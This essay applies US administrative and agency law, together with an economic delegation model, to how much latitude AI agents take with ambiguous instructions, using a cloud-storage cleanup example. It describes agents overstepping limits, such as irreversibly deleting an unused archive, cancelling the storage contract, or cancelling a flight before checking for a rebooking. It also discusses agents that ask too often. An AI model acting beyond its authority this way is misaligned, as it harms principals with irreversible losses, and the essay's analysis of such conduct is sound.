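# How much latitude an AI agent should take with ambiguous instructions: what US law on delegated power suggests

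## Ambiguous instructions and the legal comparison

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions as well as writing text, such as running commands, moving files, sending messages or spending money on someone's behalf. Its principal is the person or body whose instructions it carries out. Principals write those instructions in ordinary language, which leaves a good deal open, so the agent has to work out how much it may do. Employees, brokers and lawyers have long faced the same problem with their employers and clients, as have government agencies, which act under powers Congress gives them by statute. US law contains several competing answers to it.

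Suppose a company tells its AI agent, "Clean up our cloud storage and bring the bill down." The agent finds four ways to save money. It could delete temporary files, move old logs to cheaper storage, delete a customer archive that nobody has opened for two years, or cancel the contract with the storage provider.

Deleting temporary files is what almost anyone would mean by cleaning up, and the programs that made the files can usually make them again. Moving the logs fills a gap in the instruction, which doesn't mention logs or classes of storage, but the move serves the stated purpose and the company can reverse it at modest cost. Whether to delete the archive is less clear. "Clean up" may mean "remove what we don't use" or "put in order", and only the first reading supports deletion. Two years without use is also weak evidence that an archive is useless, since companies keep archives for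 the rare audit or lawsuit, and without a backup the deletion is final. Canceling the contract would cut the bill the most, and it fits the second half of the instruction read alone. But it would leave no storage to clean up, so hardly anyone would read the whole instruction that way.

How clearly an instruction covers a step is separate from how much harm the step would do if the agent has misread the instruction. The instruction gives little support for moving the logs, but moving them could do little harm. If the company had named the archive and ordered its deletion, the instruction would be entirely clear, but deleting the archive would be just as irreversible.

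In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test around much the same separation. They took 69 routine software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or silencing alerts, and rewrote each instruction 32 times. The rewrites varied how clearly the user stated the action, how uniquely the user identified the object, and how far a mistake would spread, while the environment and the correct action stayed fixed. The storage instruction is unclear in all three respects, because it doesn't specify what counts as cleaning, which files it covers, or whether live customer data is within reach.

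### Why instructions run out

Instructions leave out much of what an agent needs to know. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user has not specified the platform, transactions, customers or kind of marketing. Adding detail would only partly solve the problem. According to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of US law on people who act for others, even an agent with detailed and perfectly clear authority must still decide what to do at the moment of acting, when circumstances may have changed.

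Principals also leave instructions open on purpose. Kolt cites the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who observes that a principal may expect a better-trained agent to judge better when the time comes, or may think it impossible to list every contingency in advance. The company with the storage bill has probably not looked through its own account, since that is the job it wanted to hand over.

Omissions in a principal's instructions can matter more than poor wording. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Kolt quotes, warns that an AI system pursuing a stated objective will often push whatever its principal left out to an extreme value. Canceling the contract is a small example, because the company asked for a lower bill and assumed it would still have storage.

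*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what such omissions do to current agents. It ran five models in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and carries out its tool calls) on 48 tasks, for 20,160 runs in all. Each task came in a complete version and six degraded ones, in which the goal, the context or the restrictions were ambiguous or missing. Unclear or missing goals cut the rate of finished tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear or missing restrictions cut it by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those restrictions fell by 73.0 points. Some of that fall is due to the scoring, which enforced restrictions the agent had never received. Unstated restrictions can still apply, however, as in the customer archive example. If the company has a policy of keeping customer records for seven years, the policy holds even if nobody mentioned it, and a finished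 task with a smaller bill would not show that the agent broke it.

### Act, ask or stop

An agent that cannot tell what its principal wants can act on its own interpretation, ask, or stop. Each option takes more than one form.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write up the answer, classes a response as asking the user, stating an assumption and going ahead, or showing no sign of having noticed a problem. An agent that writes "I took this to include archives unopened for two years" gives its principal an assumption to correct. That is often enough for a research report, because the reader can ask for another, but it helps much less once the agent has deleted an archive. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) distinguishes a chatbot's mistake, which is usually wrong information that the user can notice and discard, from an agent's, which changes the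 state of the world. It adds that an early irreversible step limits every later correction.

Asking for clarification lets the principal make the choice, but it takes the principal's time, and as Kolt notes, asking too often undermines the purpose of delegating.

Stopping includes both outright refusals and runs in which the agent produces a plan or a dry run but neither does the job nor asks a question. Ji and colleagues counted these separately. Across the five combinations of model and harness that they tested, refusals never exceeded 2.5 percent of runs. Questions ranged from 1.7 percent, for DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness, to 44.5 percent, for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. These are not the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates may not carry over to stronger ones. Whether a hesitating agent asks a question seems to depend partly on the software around the model. Codex-5.1-mini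 asked in 31.8 percent of runs in its own harness but in 10.5 percent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped at a dry run.

Timing matters as well, because stopping after an irreversible step is of no use. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some canceled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed, and only then reported the problem. In 97 of the benchmark's 263 pairs of tasks, the reason to hold back came to light only after the agent had begun using its tools, so an agent can't always spot the problem at the outset. The storage agent might likewise find a "legal hold" label on the archive halfway through the job.

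The agent should therefore make this choice separately for each step of the instruction. The storage agent could delete the temporary files, move the logs, ask about the archive and leave the contract alone.

### Congress, government agencies and courts

American statutes often set a goal and leave the details to a government agency. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, writes rules to put the Clean Air Act into effect. An agency has only the powers that Congress confers, so every rule it makes, license it issues or penalty it imposes rests on some reading of a statute. People who object can sue, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 directs federal courts to set aside actions that exceed statutory authority. *Chevron Deference* (Barczewski, 2023) explains that the law therefore has to settle whose interpretation prevails when the agency and the court read the same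 statute differently.

In *Chevron* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court told courts to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of a statute it administers when the statute is silent or ambiguous. The Court therefore let the EPA count all the equipment in one plant as a single "stationary source" of pollution. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron* and required judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 20, 2026) held that a 1977 emergency statute letting the President "regulate" imports does not authorize tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance.

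The delegate in the tariff case was the President, not a government agency, but the dispute is much like the one over the canceled storage contract. In both, the delegate believed that a general word covered a very large step.

The roles carry over to AI fairly naturally. Congress corresponds to whoever instructs the AI agent (the user, the company that deploys it, or the developer that trained it), and the government agency corresponds to the AI agent. The court corresponds to a reviewer, which is anyone or anything that judges whether the agent stayed within its instructions, such as a supervisor, a monitoring system or, in serious cases, a court. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, makes a similar comparison for the narrower purpose of deciding which parts of AI governance people might hand to AI systems. Caputo considers the law relevant because government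 agencies know more about their fields than the legislators who created them or the judges who check them, yet sometimes drift from their purpose. Both seem true of capable AI agents as well.

Caputo also concedes that administrative law fits the problems of AI badly in many areas, and some of the mismatches are easy to see. Congress gives its instructions in one enacted text, while the storage agent may be working under a developer's general rules, a company policy and an employee's single sentence all at once. Congress can seldom clarify a statute on request, but the employee might answer a message within a minute. Courts also tend to rule after the action has been taken. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) puts the tariffs collected before the ruling at more than $200 billion. A government can repay money, but a reviewer who learns of the deletion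 months later cannot restore the archive. A monitoring system, unlike a court, can sometimes intervene before the agent acts.

### A rule for reviewers is not a rule for agents

The largest difficulty with the comparison is that *Chevron* and *Loper Bright* cover how a reviewer should treat a delegate's interpretation, but not directly how the delegate should interpret. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) states that neither decision applies directly to government agencies, which had to interpret their statutes while *Chevron* was in force and still must. *Loper Bright* changed who has the final say when somebody challenges an interpretation in court. If nobody does, the government agency will probably be the only interpreter, and the same is likely to be true of an AI agent for most of the small steps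 it takes.

Suppose a supervisor at the storage company accepts any reasonable choice the AI agent makes. The agent deletes the archive. The supervisor would have kept it but accepts the deletion, because "clean up" can reasonably mean that. This policy gave the agent no reason to choose deletion over another reasonable reading, since the supervisor would have accepted either. A stricter supervisor, who compares each step with their own best reading of the instruction, gives the agent a reason to be careful, but that still doesn't settle how hard the agent should look for that reading or whether it should ask for clarification.

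Rules for reviewers also influence delegates. *Chevron* addressed only judges, but it changed how officials read their statutes. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2014 survey of officials who draft regulations, in which 43 percent agreed or strongly agreed that their agencies would interpret statutes more aggressively if they expected *Chevron* deference, and another 40 percent somewhat agreed. These are opinions about a hypothetical, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, recalled that before *Chevron* the agency's lawyers looked for a statute's single best meaning, and that afterward they mapped the range of permissible meanings and policymakers picked one.

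Courts have limited influence on how agencies read statutes. *Working with Statutes*, an article in the Texas Law Review, draws on 39 interviews with officials from eleven government agencies. The officials wanted policies that would survive in court, but they also read their statutes in light of their agency's mission and what would work. Quite a few were unsure what textualism was, though it is one of the main theories judges use to interpret statutes. Officials who volunteer for interviews may describe themselves flatteringly, but their accounts are still hard to reconcile with the idea that delegates simply copy their reviewers' methods.

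Someone with authority over the delegate can also turn a reviewer's rule into an instruction. *Executive Order 14219* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the heads of government agencies 60 days to identify several kinds of existing regulations, including those that rest on anything other than the best reading of a statute and those that address matters of social, political or economic significance without clear statutory authority. It also told them to weigh the same factors before issuing new regulations. The President had to issue an order to make these judicial tests part of the agencies' own instructions. The order exempts military, national security, foreign affairs and immigration functions, among others, so it covers less than the judicial rules it borrows from.

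Reviewers may influence AI agents more directly, because developers can train a model on a reviewer's verdicts. Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding agents for completed tasks favors the readiness to act that they found in their tests, though they did not check this with a training experiment. If they are right, a lenient reviewer in training could produce an agent that treats every tolerable reading of an instruction as permission.

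The company with the storage bill therefore has to write one rule for the AI agent and one for the person who checks the logs, and the two rules can differ. It could tell the agent to follow the reading the company most likely intended and to ask before deleting anything it cannot restore. It could tell the person checking the logs not to object to a step merely because they would have chosen differently.

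## The case for letting the agent fill the gaps

At its most generous, the company with the storage bill could let its AI agent settle whatever the instruction leaves open, as long as the choice is reasonable. Federal courts reviewed government agencies on much the same terms for forty years, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024. The Court's original reasons for the practice are still worth taking seriously. They concern why someone would hand over a job without fully specifying it and who is best placed to fill in the rest, questions that also arise outside government.

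### The bubble over the plant

The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984), a case about permits for polluting factories. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make states that had missed the national air quality standards require permits with strict conditions for "new or modified major stationary sources" of pollution. A company that wanted to replace one boiler therefore needed to know whether the boiler was itself a source or only part of one.

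The statute did not settle this. A definition elsewhere in the Act covered "any building, structure, facility, or installation" that emits pollution. "Building" suggests that each unit counts separately, while "facility" can easily mean a whole plant. In 1980 the EPA adopted a dual definition, under which a significant increase from a single component triggered the permit requirement even if cuts elsewhere in the plant fully offset it. After a new administration took office in 1981 and began a government-wide review of regulation, the EPA instead let states treat a plant as though it were under one bubble. A company could then modify equipment without meeting the permit conditions as long as the plant's total emissions didn't rise significantly. The EPA argued that the dual definition had discouraged companies from replacing old, dirty equipment with cleaner machines. The Natural Resources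 Defense Council, an environmental group, sued.

The court of appeals struck down the regulation. It accepted that neither the text nor the legislative history gave a clear answer, so it reasoned from the permit program's purpose, which was to improve the air and not merely keep it from getting worse. It concluded that a bubble was inappropriate in such a program. All six Supreme Court justices who took part in the case disagreed. They thought the appeals court was wrong to supply its own definition after finding that Congress had not supplied one.

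Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion set out a two-step test. A court first uses the ordinary tools of interpretation to decide whether Congress has directly addressed the precise question. If Congress has, its answer binds both the court and the agency. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the court asks only whether the agency's answer is permissible. That answer need not be the only permissible reading, or the one the court would have chosen. The Court upheld the EPA's bubble because Congress had wanted both cleaner air and room for economic growth, and the EPA had reasonably explained how its definition served both.

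A supervisor at the storage company could use the same steps. Canceling the storage contract fails the first step, since the instruction as a whole plainly implies that the company will keep storing things. Moving the old logs reaches the second step because the instruction doesn't mention them, and it passes easily.

### Why the Court deferred

Barczewski finds three reasons in the opinion: delegation, expertise and political accountability. The delegation argument is that when Congress tells an agency to run a program and leaves a gap in the statute, it implicitly authorizes the agency to fill the gap. The Court offered three possible explanations for the gap in the Clean Air Act. Congress might have wanted the EPA's experts to strike the balance, it might never have considered the question at that level of detail, or its members might have failed to agree, with each side taking its chances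 with the agency. The Court said it did not matter which had happened.

Dickinson (2023), in *Calibrating Chevron for Preemption*, considers the inference reasonable in many cases. Members of Congress are generalists who are glad to leave technical detail to specialists. A vague statute also lets them take credit for a broad goal while the agency takes the blame for the controversial particulars. Dickinson still treats the inference as a rule of thumb that is often wrong.

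The Court reasoned that the agency should fill the gap, rather than a judge, because the agency has more expertise and is more accountable. Pollution control is technical and complex, and judges are not experts in it. It also requires trading growth against clean air, which is a political choice. Agency heads don't face voters, but they answer to a President who does, whereas federal judges have no constituency. The EPA could therefore properly rely on the new administration's views when it changed its definition in 1981. The Court expected such changes, and wrote that an agency must keep reconsidering its interpretations.

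Justice Antonin Scalia gave the rule a more skeptical defense in a 1989 article in the Duke Law Journal. He thought that in most cases Congress had not considered the ambiguity at all, so its "intent" to delegate was largely a fiction. He saw expertise as a good practical reason for listening to an agency, but not as a legal justification. He defended *Chevron* because it was clear. Courts had previously searched each statute for signs that Congress wanted them to defer, which produced uncertainty and lawsuits. Under a single presumption, Congress knew in advance that agencies would resolve the ambiguities it left, and it could write a more specific statute if it didn't want that. Looking back on the article, Scalia (2014) again described *Chevron*'s innovation as a "blanket default rule" that treated ambiguity as a delegation.

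This defense holds even if Congress intended nothing in particular. It requires only that the people who write the instructions know the rule and can choose wording that avoids it.

### Carrying the reasons over to AI agents

Delegation is, if anything, easier to infer for the storage company than for Congress. The company named no files, so an agent that could touch only what the instruction named would have nothing to do.

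That supports the small choices better than the large ones, though. Suppose the finance department wanted the customer archive deleted, the legal department wanted it kept, and they settled on "clean up" because they couldn't agree on anything more precise. An agent that deletes the archive decides that dispute for them. The Court accepted agencies resolving such disputes in Congress, but the losing side there could at least try to pass another statute, whereas the legal department cannot get the archive back.

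Scalia's defense is harder to apply to AI agents. Congress has professional drafters, who can learn a background rule and plan for it. A person typing one sentence to an AI agent may not know how the agent handles whatever the instruction leaves out, and the tests by Ji and colleagues showed that some agents ask far more often than others. A company can't write its instructions around a default that changes when it switches products. Developers could help by publishing a default and training their agents to keep to it. Until agents are that predictable, the argument from clarity is more a reason to create a background rule than to trust the existing ones.

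Expertise carries over much better. After an hour in the storage account, the agent knows which files other programs depend on and what each class of storage costs, and the manager who gave the instruction knows neither. This matters more now that people can hand over larger jobs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

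Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days for a skilled person. Nobody can foresee most of the choices in a job of that length, and an agent that stops to ask about each one gradually returns the work to the person who delegated it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so waiting for replies adds proportionally more to the total time. An agent that could finish in six hours but stops four times and waits two hours for each reply spends eight hours waiting.

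There are reasons to discount the 27 hours. That figure is for a 50 percent success rate, and a principal would usually want a job done properly more often than that. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed, but that a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27 hours anywhere from about 12 to 62. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the benchmark tells us little about ordinary work. Naam estimates that, at an 80 percent success rate, horizons based on METR's measure are 33 times the one OpenAI reports for work inside the company and 41 times Google's. But even a job of an hour or two contains dozens of small choices, so the case against an agent constantly asking questions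 doesn't depend on the exact figure.

The argument from expertise depends more on the kind of task than on its length. The 27 hours apply to tasks with answers that someone can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on METR's tasks that call for judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Filling a gap in an instruction can be more like these tasks than like coding, because no automatic test will show whether the company would have wanted to keep its archive. An agent's expertise is therefore a good reason to let it choose the storage class, but a much weaker reason to let it decide how much the company values old customer records.

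The accountability argument for *Chevron* doesn't carry over to an AI agent, which has no electorate and no President above it whom voters can remove. The storage company can replace the agent, but it can also replace the supervisor who checks the logs, so that is no reason to prefer the agent. The Court preferred agencies to judges for policy choices because agencies were closer to the voters. Here the supervisor is closer to the principal than the agent is. The supervisor works for the company and may lose a job over a bad decision, while the agent came from an outside developer with its own priorities. If either of them should decide whether a lower bill is worth losing an archive, it is the supervisor.

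This seriously weakens the view, because the Court relied on accountability specifically for choices between competing aims. The arguments from delegation and expertise still support giving the agent latitude over facts and methods.

### What latitude is worth

Economists also make a case for latitude that doesn't depend on Congress or elections. Bengt Holmström set out the standard model in the late 1970s, and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano developed it in 1991. The model shows when a principal gains by handing a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different.

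The right action depends on a state of the world, s, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal wants an action a equal to s but can't observe s. The agent observes s but prefers s + b, where b is the agent's bias. The principal loses (a − s)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The principal can't use bonuses or fines to change what the agent wants. In the storage example, s could be the share of the stored data that is useless and a the share the agent deletes. An agent trained to save money might want to delete 20 percentage points too much, so b would be 0.2.

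A principal who decides alone can do no better than choose 1/2, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the principal gives the agent full latitude, the agent overshoots by b whatever the state, so the loss is b². When b is 0.2, the loss is 0.04, less than half the loss from deciding alone. Full latitude gives the smaller loss for any bias below about 0.29, even though the principal knows the agent will overshoot every time, because the agent's information reduces the loss by more than its bias adds.

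A ceiling does better still. Suppose the principal forbids any action above 1 − b, which is 0.8 here. When s is below 0.6, the agent takes its preferred action and overshoots by 0.2, as before. This happens in 60 percent of cases and contributes 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the average loss. When s is above 0.6, the agent wants to exceed the ceiling but has to stop at 0.8. That is too high or too low by at most 0.2, and these cases add only about 0.005. The average loss is therefore about 0.029, and the general formula is b² − (4/3)b³ for any bias up to 1/2.

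The ceiling belongs at 0.8 because when the agent reaches it, the principal can infer only that s is between 0.6 and 1, and the best single action for that range is its midpoint. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, credits the economists Eugen Kováč and Tymofiy Mylovanov with proving that this ceiling is the best rule in the uniform case, even when the principal may use lotteries.

| Agent's bias (b) | Best ceiling | Loss with full latitude | Loss with the ceiling |
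|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The more closely the agent's wishes match the principal's, the higher the best ceiling, so a more trusted agent gets more latitude. The ceiling reaches 1 only when the bias is zero, so a principal gains by limiting even a fairly trusted agent. That gain may be small, however. A ceiling removes about 27 percent of the loss at a bias of 0.2 but less than 7 percent at 0.05, where the burden of enforcing it might outweigh the benefit. A ceiling is most useful with a moderately trustworthy agent. At a bias of 0.3, full latitude is worse than deciding without the agent's information, but latitude under a ceiling is a good deal better. At 0.5, the agent would always choose the ceiling, and the principal might as well decide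 alone.

Ceilings of this kind are common. Jia's examples include spending limits, price caps, limits on government deficits and the maximum tariffs countries agree to in trade deals.

### How far the model stretches

In the model, the principal knows the agent's bias, but few companies could measure an AI agent's tendency to delete too much. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, studies a principal who is unsure of the bias. If the principal's losses rise steeply enough as errors grow, the best policy is still a single ceiling for every agent. Uncertainty about an agent's bias is therefore no reason for a company to abandon a limit, though it makes the right limit harder to choose.

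The principal also has to know how likely the various states are. He, Li and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Delegation without Priors* and look for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. By that measure, no fixed limit improves on full latitude for a bias of up to 1/2, where the loss under full latitude is always b². A ceiling at 1 − b is no worse in the worst case, because the action never misses by more than b, and it still helps if the states turn out to be evenly spread. He, Li and colleagues show that a principal can do better by drawing the limits at random. At a bias of 0.2, though, their formula cuts the worst-case loss only from 0.04 to about 0.039, which hardly seems worth varying the limit for.

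A short list of permitted actions sometimes works better than a ceiling. In one of Jia's examples, the principal wants either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the agent always prefers 0.1 more. If the principal permits only those two actions, the agent picks the right one every time, because the other is much further from what the agent wants. Even the best ceiling leaves the principal with an average loss of 0.005. A company that can name the few sensible outcomes in advance should probably give its agent a list of them.

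Real jobs also involve more than one decision. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers an agent that makes two decisions and is so biased that latitude over either one alone would be worthless. The principal can still gain by fixing the sum of the two actions and letting the agent choose the split. For example, an agent that would overspend on everything can still show which item needs the money more by how it divides a fixed budget.

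Two omissions matter more for AI agents. In the model, errors in either direction are equally bad, but deleting too much is usually worse than deleting too little, and a principal who cares about that difference would set the ceiling lower. The model also leaves out the possibility that the agent could ask. Its numbers therefore measure the value of latitude only against an uninformed decision, while at a company where a manager can answer a quick message, the agent could ask instead.

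### An agent that profits from ambiguity

In the model, the ceiling is a number, so everyone can see when the agent has reached it. Under *Chevron*, the limit was whatever a court would accept as reasonable. The agency's power began wherever the statute was unclear, so an agency that wanted more power had a motive to find statutes unclear. Sunstein (2019), in *Chevron As Law*, reports the critics' complaint that the decision set the fox to guard the henhouse, and admits he made a version of it in 1987. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, objected in 2016 that an agency could choose a "weak (but defensible)" reading and a court could then defer to it. That reading would have the force of law even if everyone involved agreed it was not the best one.

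An AI agent could end up in the same position without trying to exploit anyone's wording. If developers reward it for savings during training, they favor whatever readings allow more deletion, and there are many such readings in ordinary language.

Sunstein answers that *Chevron*, properly applied, already contains the remedy. Judges must decide for themselves whether a statute is ambiguous, so an agency gains nothing by declaring that it is. Even when a statute is ambiguous, judges must strike down an arbitrary or unreasonable reading. At the storage company, the supervisor would likewise decide whether the instruction left open what to do with the archive, reading it together with the company's other policies. If a retention policy covered the archive, the supervisor would find no ambiguity and would not need to consider whether the agent's reading was reasonable.

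Reasonableness at the second step can also depend on how the agent reached its decision. The Court counted it in the EPA's favor that the agency had considered the matter in detail and given its reasons. An AI agent that deleted the archive only because it was old, without looking for a backup or a retention policy, would struggle to meet that standard, even though "clean up" can mean "remove what we don't use".

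The reply works well against an outlandish reading, but less well against a steady bias within the reasonable range. In the model, the agent with a bias of 0.2 goes too far in 60 percent of cases without reaching the ceiling. A supervisor who judged those decisions one at a time might find them all reasonable, but one who reviewed a few hundred together would be more likely to notice that the doubtful calls nearly always went the same way.

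## The case for the principal's best reading, checked by someone else

The supervisor at the storage company could ask what the company most likely meant, rather than whether a step was reasonable. On this view, an unclear instruction gives the AI agent no freedom of its own. The agent has to look for its principal's meaning just as it would if the instruction were clear, and if the supervisor disagrees with its reading, the supervisor's prevails.

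Federal courts have reviewed government agencies this way since June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The rules for employees, brokers and other human agents are much older and have a similar aim, but are more lenient about honest mistakes.

### Who pays for the observer

*Loper Bright* began as a dispute over observers on herring boats. Under the Magnuson-Stevens Act, regional councils draw up plans for managing fish stocks, and a plan may require boats to carry an observer who collects data. The Act names three groups that must cover the observers' costs: foreign vessels, boats in certain quota programs, and boats in the North Pacific council's waters. It caps the fees for the last two groups at 2 or 3 percent of the value of the catch. It has no similar provision on observer costs for Atlantic herring boats.

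The National Marine Fisheries Service, which administers the Act, once paid for the herring observers itself. In 2020 it issued a rule that aimed to put observers on half of the trips by certain boats and made the owners pay whenever the government didn't. The Service estimated that this would cost owners up to $710 a day and could cut their annual returns by as much as 20 percent. Several fishing companies sued.

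Judge Justin Walker of the federal appeals court in Washington thought that Congress had excluded everyone else by naming three groups that must pay. His two colleagues found the statute not "wholly unambiguous", so under *Chevron* they accepted the agency's reading as reasonable. Another appeals court upheld the same rule in a parallel case, partly because businesses normally bear the cost of complying with regulations.

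The Supreme Court took the cases only to decide what to do about *Chevron*. Six justices voted to overrule it (FindLaw, 2024), and they sent both cases back without settling who pays for the observers. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which directs reviewing courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". The Act sets deferential standards for reviewing an agency's policy choices and findings of fact, but none for questions of law.

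Roberts also rejected the idea that an ambiguity is a delegation. Many ambiguities are accidents, he wrote. When no government agency is involved, judges use every tool they have to find the best reading of an unclear statute, rather than settling for a permissible one. He saw no reason to do otherwise because an agency had offered a reading. Agencies know their fields, but they can share that knowledge with a court without deciding what the statute means. He thought deference was perhaps least appropriate when the ambiguity concerned the agency's own power.

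That last argument applies with some force to AI agents. When a storage agent decides whether it may delete the archive, it is judging how far its own authority extends, and a trained tendency to delete too much could distort that judgment as easily as any other.

Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress's instructions sometimes don't settle a question. Roberts answered that every statute, however impenetrable, has a single best meaning. He had a practical point, since a judge must rule for one side. But having to decide doesn't show that the principal ever had an answer in mind. If the storage company's finance and legal departments never agreed about the archive, a supervisor can decide what happens to it, but there is no company intention to discover. An agent, unlike a judge, can also leave the archive alone and ask the company to decide.

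### What the agent's opinion is still worth

Courts may still consult an agency's interpretation for guidance. The principle comes from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a dispute over whether employees who stayed at a packing plant to answer fire alarms were working while they waited. Under *Skidmore*, an agency's view carries weight to the extent that it is persuasive, which depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning was, and whether it has been consistent. Roberts traced this kind of respect to the early nineteenth century. Courts then gave particular weight to readings that officials adopted soon after a statute passed and kept to, but were never bound by them.

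A supervisor could treat an AI agent's interpretation the same way. Suppose the agent proposes deleting the archive, reporting that a full backup exists and that the company deleted a similar archive last spring. The supervisor may not have known either fact, and both make deletion a more plausible reading. The agent's bare statement that "clean up" means "delete" deserves no special weight, because the supervisor can read the instruction too.

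Consistency would also matter. If an agent interprets the same phrase differently from one run to the next, the supervisor has little reason to trust either reading. Timing would matter too, since a reading the agent recorded before acting can't be an excuse invented afterward. The supervisor should still check the important facts, because according to Kolt, whether AI agents accurately communicate what they know is an open scientific question.

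### When the best reading grants latitude

Roberts accepted that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency a choice. Some statutes expressly leave an agency to define a term, and others use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then works out the limits of the choice and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Courts now have to find this latitude in the statute, rather than presume it from a lack of clarity alone as they did under *Chevron*.

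The opinion offers few clues about how to recognize an implied grant. In *The Gray Area*, Stephenson (2026) proposes a test based on two older Supreme Court cases, *Gray v. Powell* (1941) and *NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944). When a statute requires an agency to apply an imprecise term to particular cases, for example in issuing permits or imposing penalties, courts would presume that Congress left the agency to draw the line, within reason. Courts would themselves decide any question they can answer by analyzing the statute's text and structure in the abstract, however hard it is. Such questions often involve a choice between a few distinct alternatives.

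*Gray* involved both kinds of question. The Court accepted the government's finding that a particular business was not a "producer" of coal, but it decided for itself whether "other disposal" of coal covered a transaction in which ownership didn't change hands. By this test, the dispute in *Chevron* over whether a "source" meant a whole plant or a single unit looks like a question for the court, since the answer didn't depend on the facts of any particular factory.

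The test works well for the storage company. The agent has to sort thousands of files, and the company can hardly have expected to approve each one, so it makes sense to infer that the agent may decide which files are temporary and how old a log must be to count as old. But whether "clean up" covers deleting customer records at all is a question about what the instruction means, and the supervisor can answer it without opening a file.

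But Stephenson's test is a recommendation to judges, not settled law. Roberts described the older deference as limited to decisions that depended on specific facts, and noted that the Court had applied it inconsistently even in those cases. Litigants already disagree about what *Loper Bright* requires. In one copyright case that Stephenson cites, the losing applicant argued that the court had to decide independently what "originality" means. The Copyright Office replied that the best reading of a statute may be that it delegates such a judgment. A 2025 Supreme Court decision gives some support to the broader view of delegation. According to Stephenson, the Court indicated that words such as "significant" and "feasible" imply delegation.

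### What a human agent may assume

The common law of agency covers people who agree to act for someone else under that person's control, not government agencies. Unlike *Loper Bright*, it gives directions to the agent as well as to the court.

An agent has "actual authority" to do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, which Kolt quotes, says the agent must "infer, in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done". The agent has authority for an act only if it reasonably believes that the principal has consented to it. The agent must obey the principal's lawful instructions and stay within this authority.

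*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who learns at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends the document by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the Postal Service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to spend the $150, given the urgency and the lack of direction. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives a similar example in which the principal sets a limit of $100. An agent who spends $150 without authority has to cover the extra $50.

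Implied authority can extend well beyond the words of the instruction. Desai and Riedl cite a 1999 case in which a federal court in Texas held that an agent's authority to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transportation.

The boss might not have chosen FedEx, since a cheaper service could have met the deadline, but the assistant had authority to use FedEx because the choice was reasonable. Agency law directs the agent toward what the principal actually wants, as courts now look for what Congress meant, but it tolerates a reasonable mistake, somewhat as *Chevron* did. A principal who leaves a great deal open may therefore be bound by a result they regret.

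Even a conscientious agent can misread an instruction, because agent and principal read the same words from different positions. The Restatement, for which DeMott served as reporter, recognizes that this difference alone can lead an agent to depart from instructions. The storage agent sees an archive that costs money every month and nobody has opened in two years. A manager who remembers the last audit sees records the company may need again. Both could explain their reading of "clean up" in good faith.

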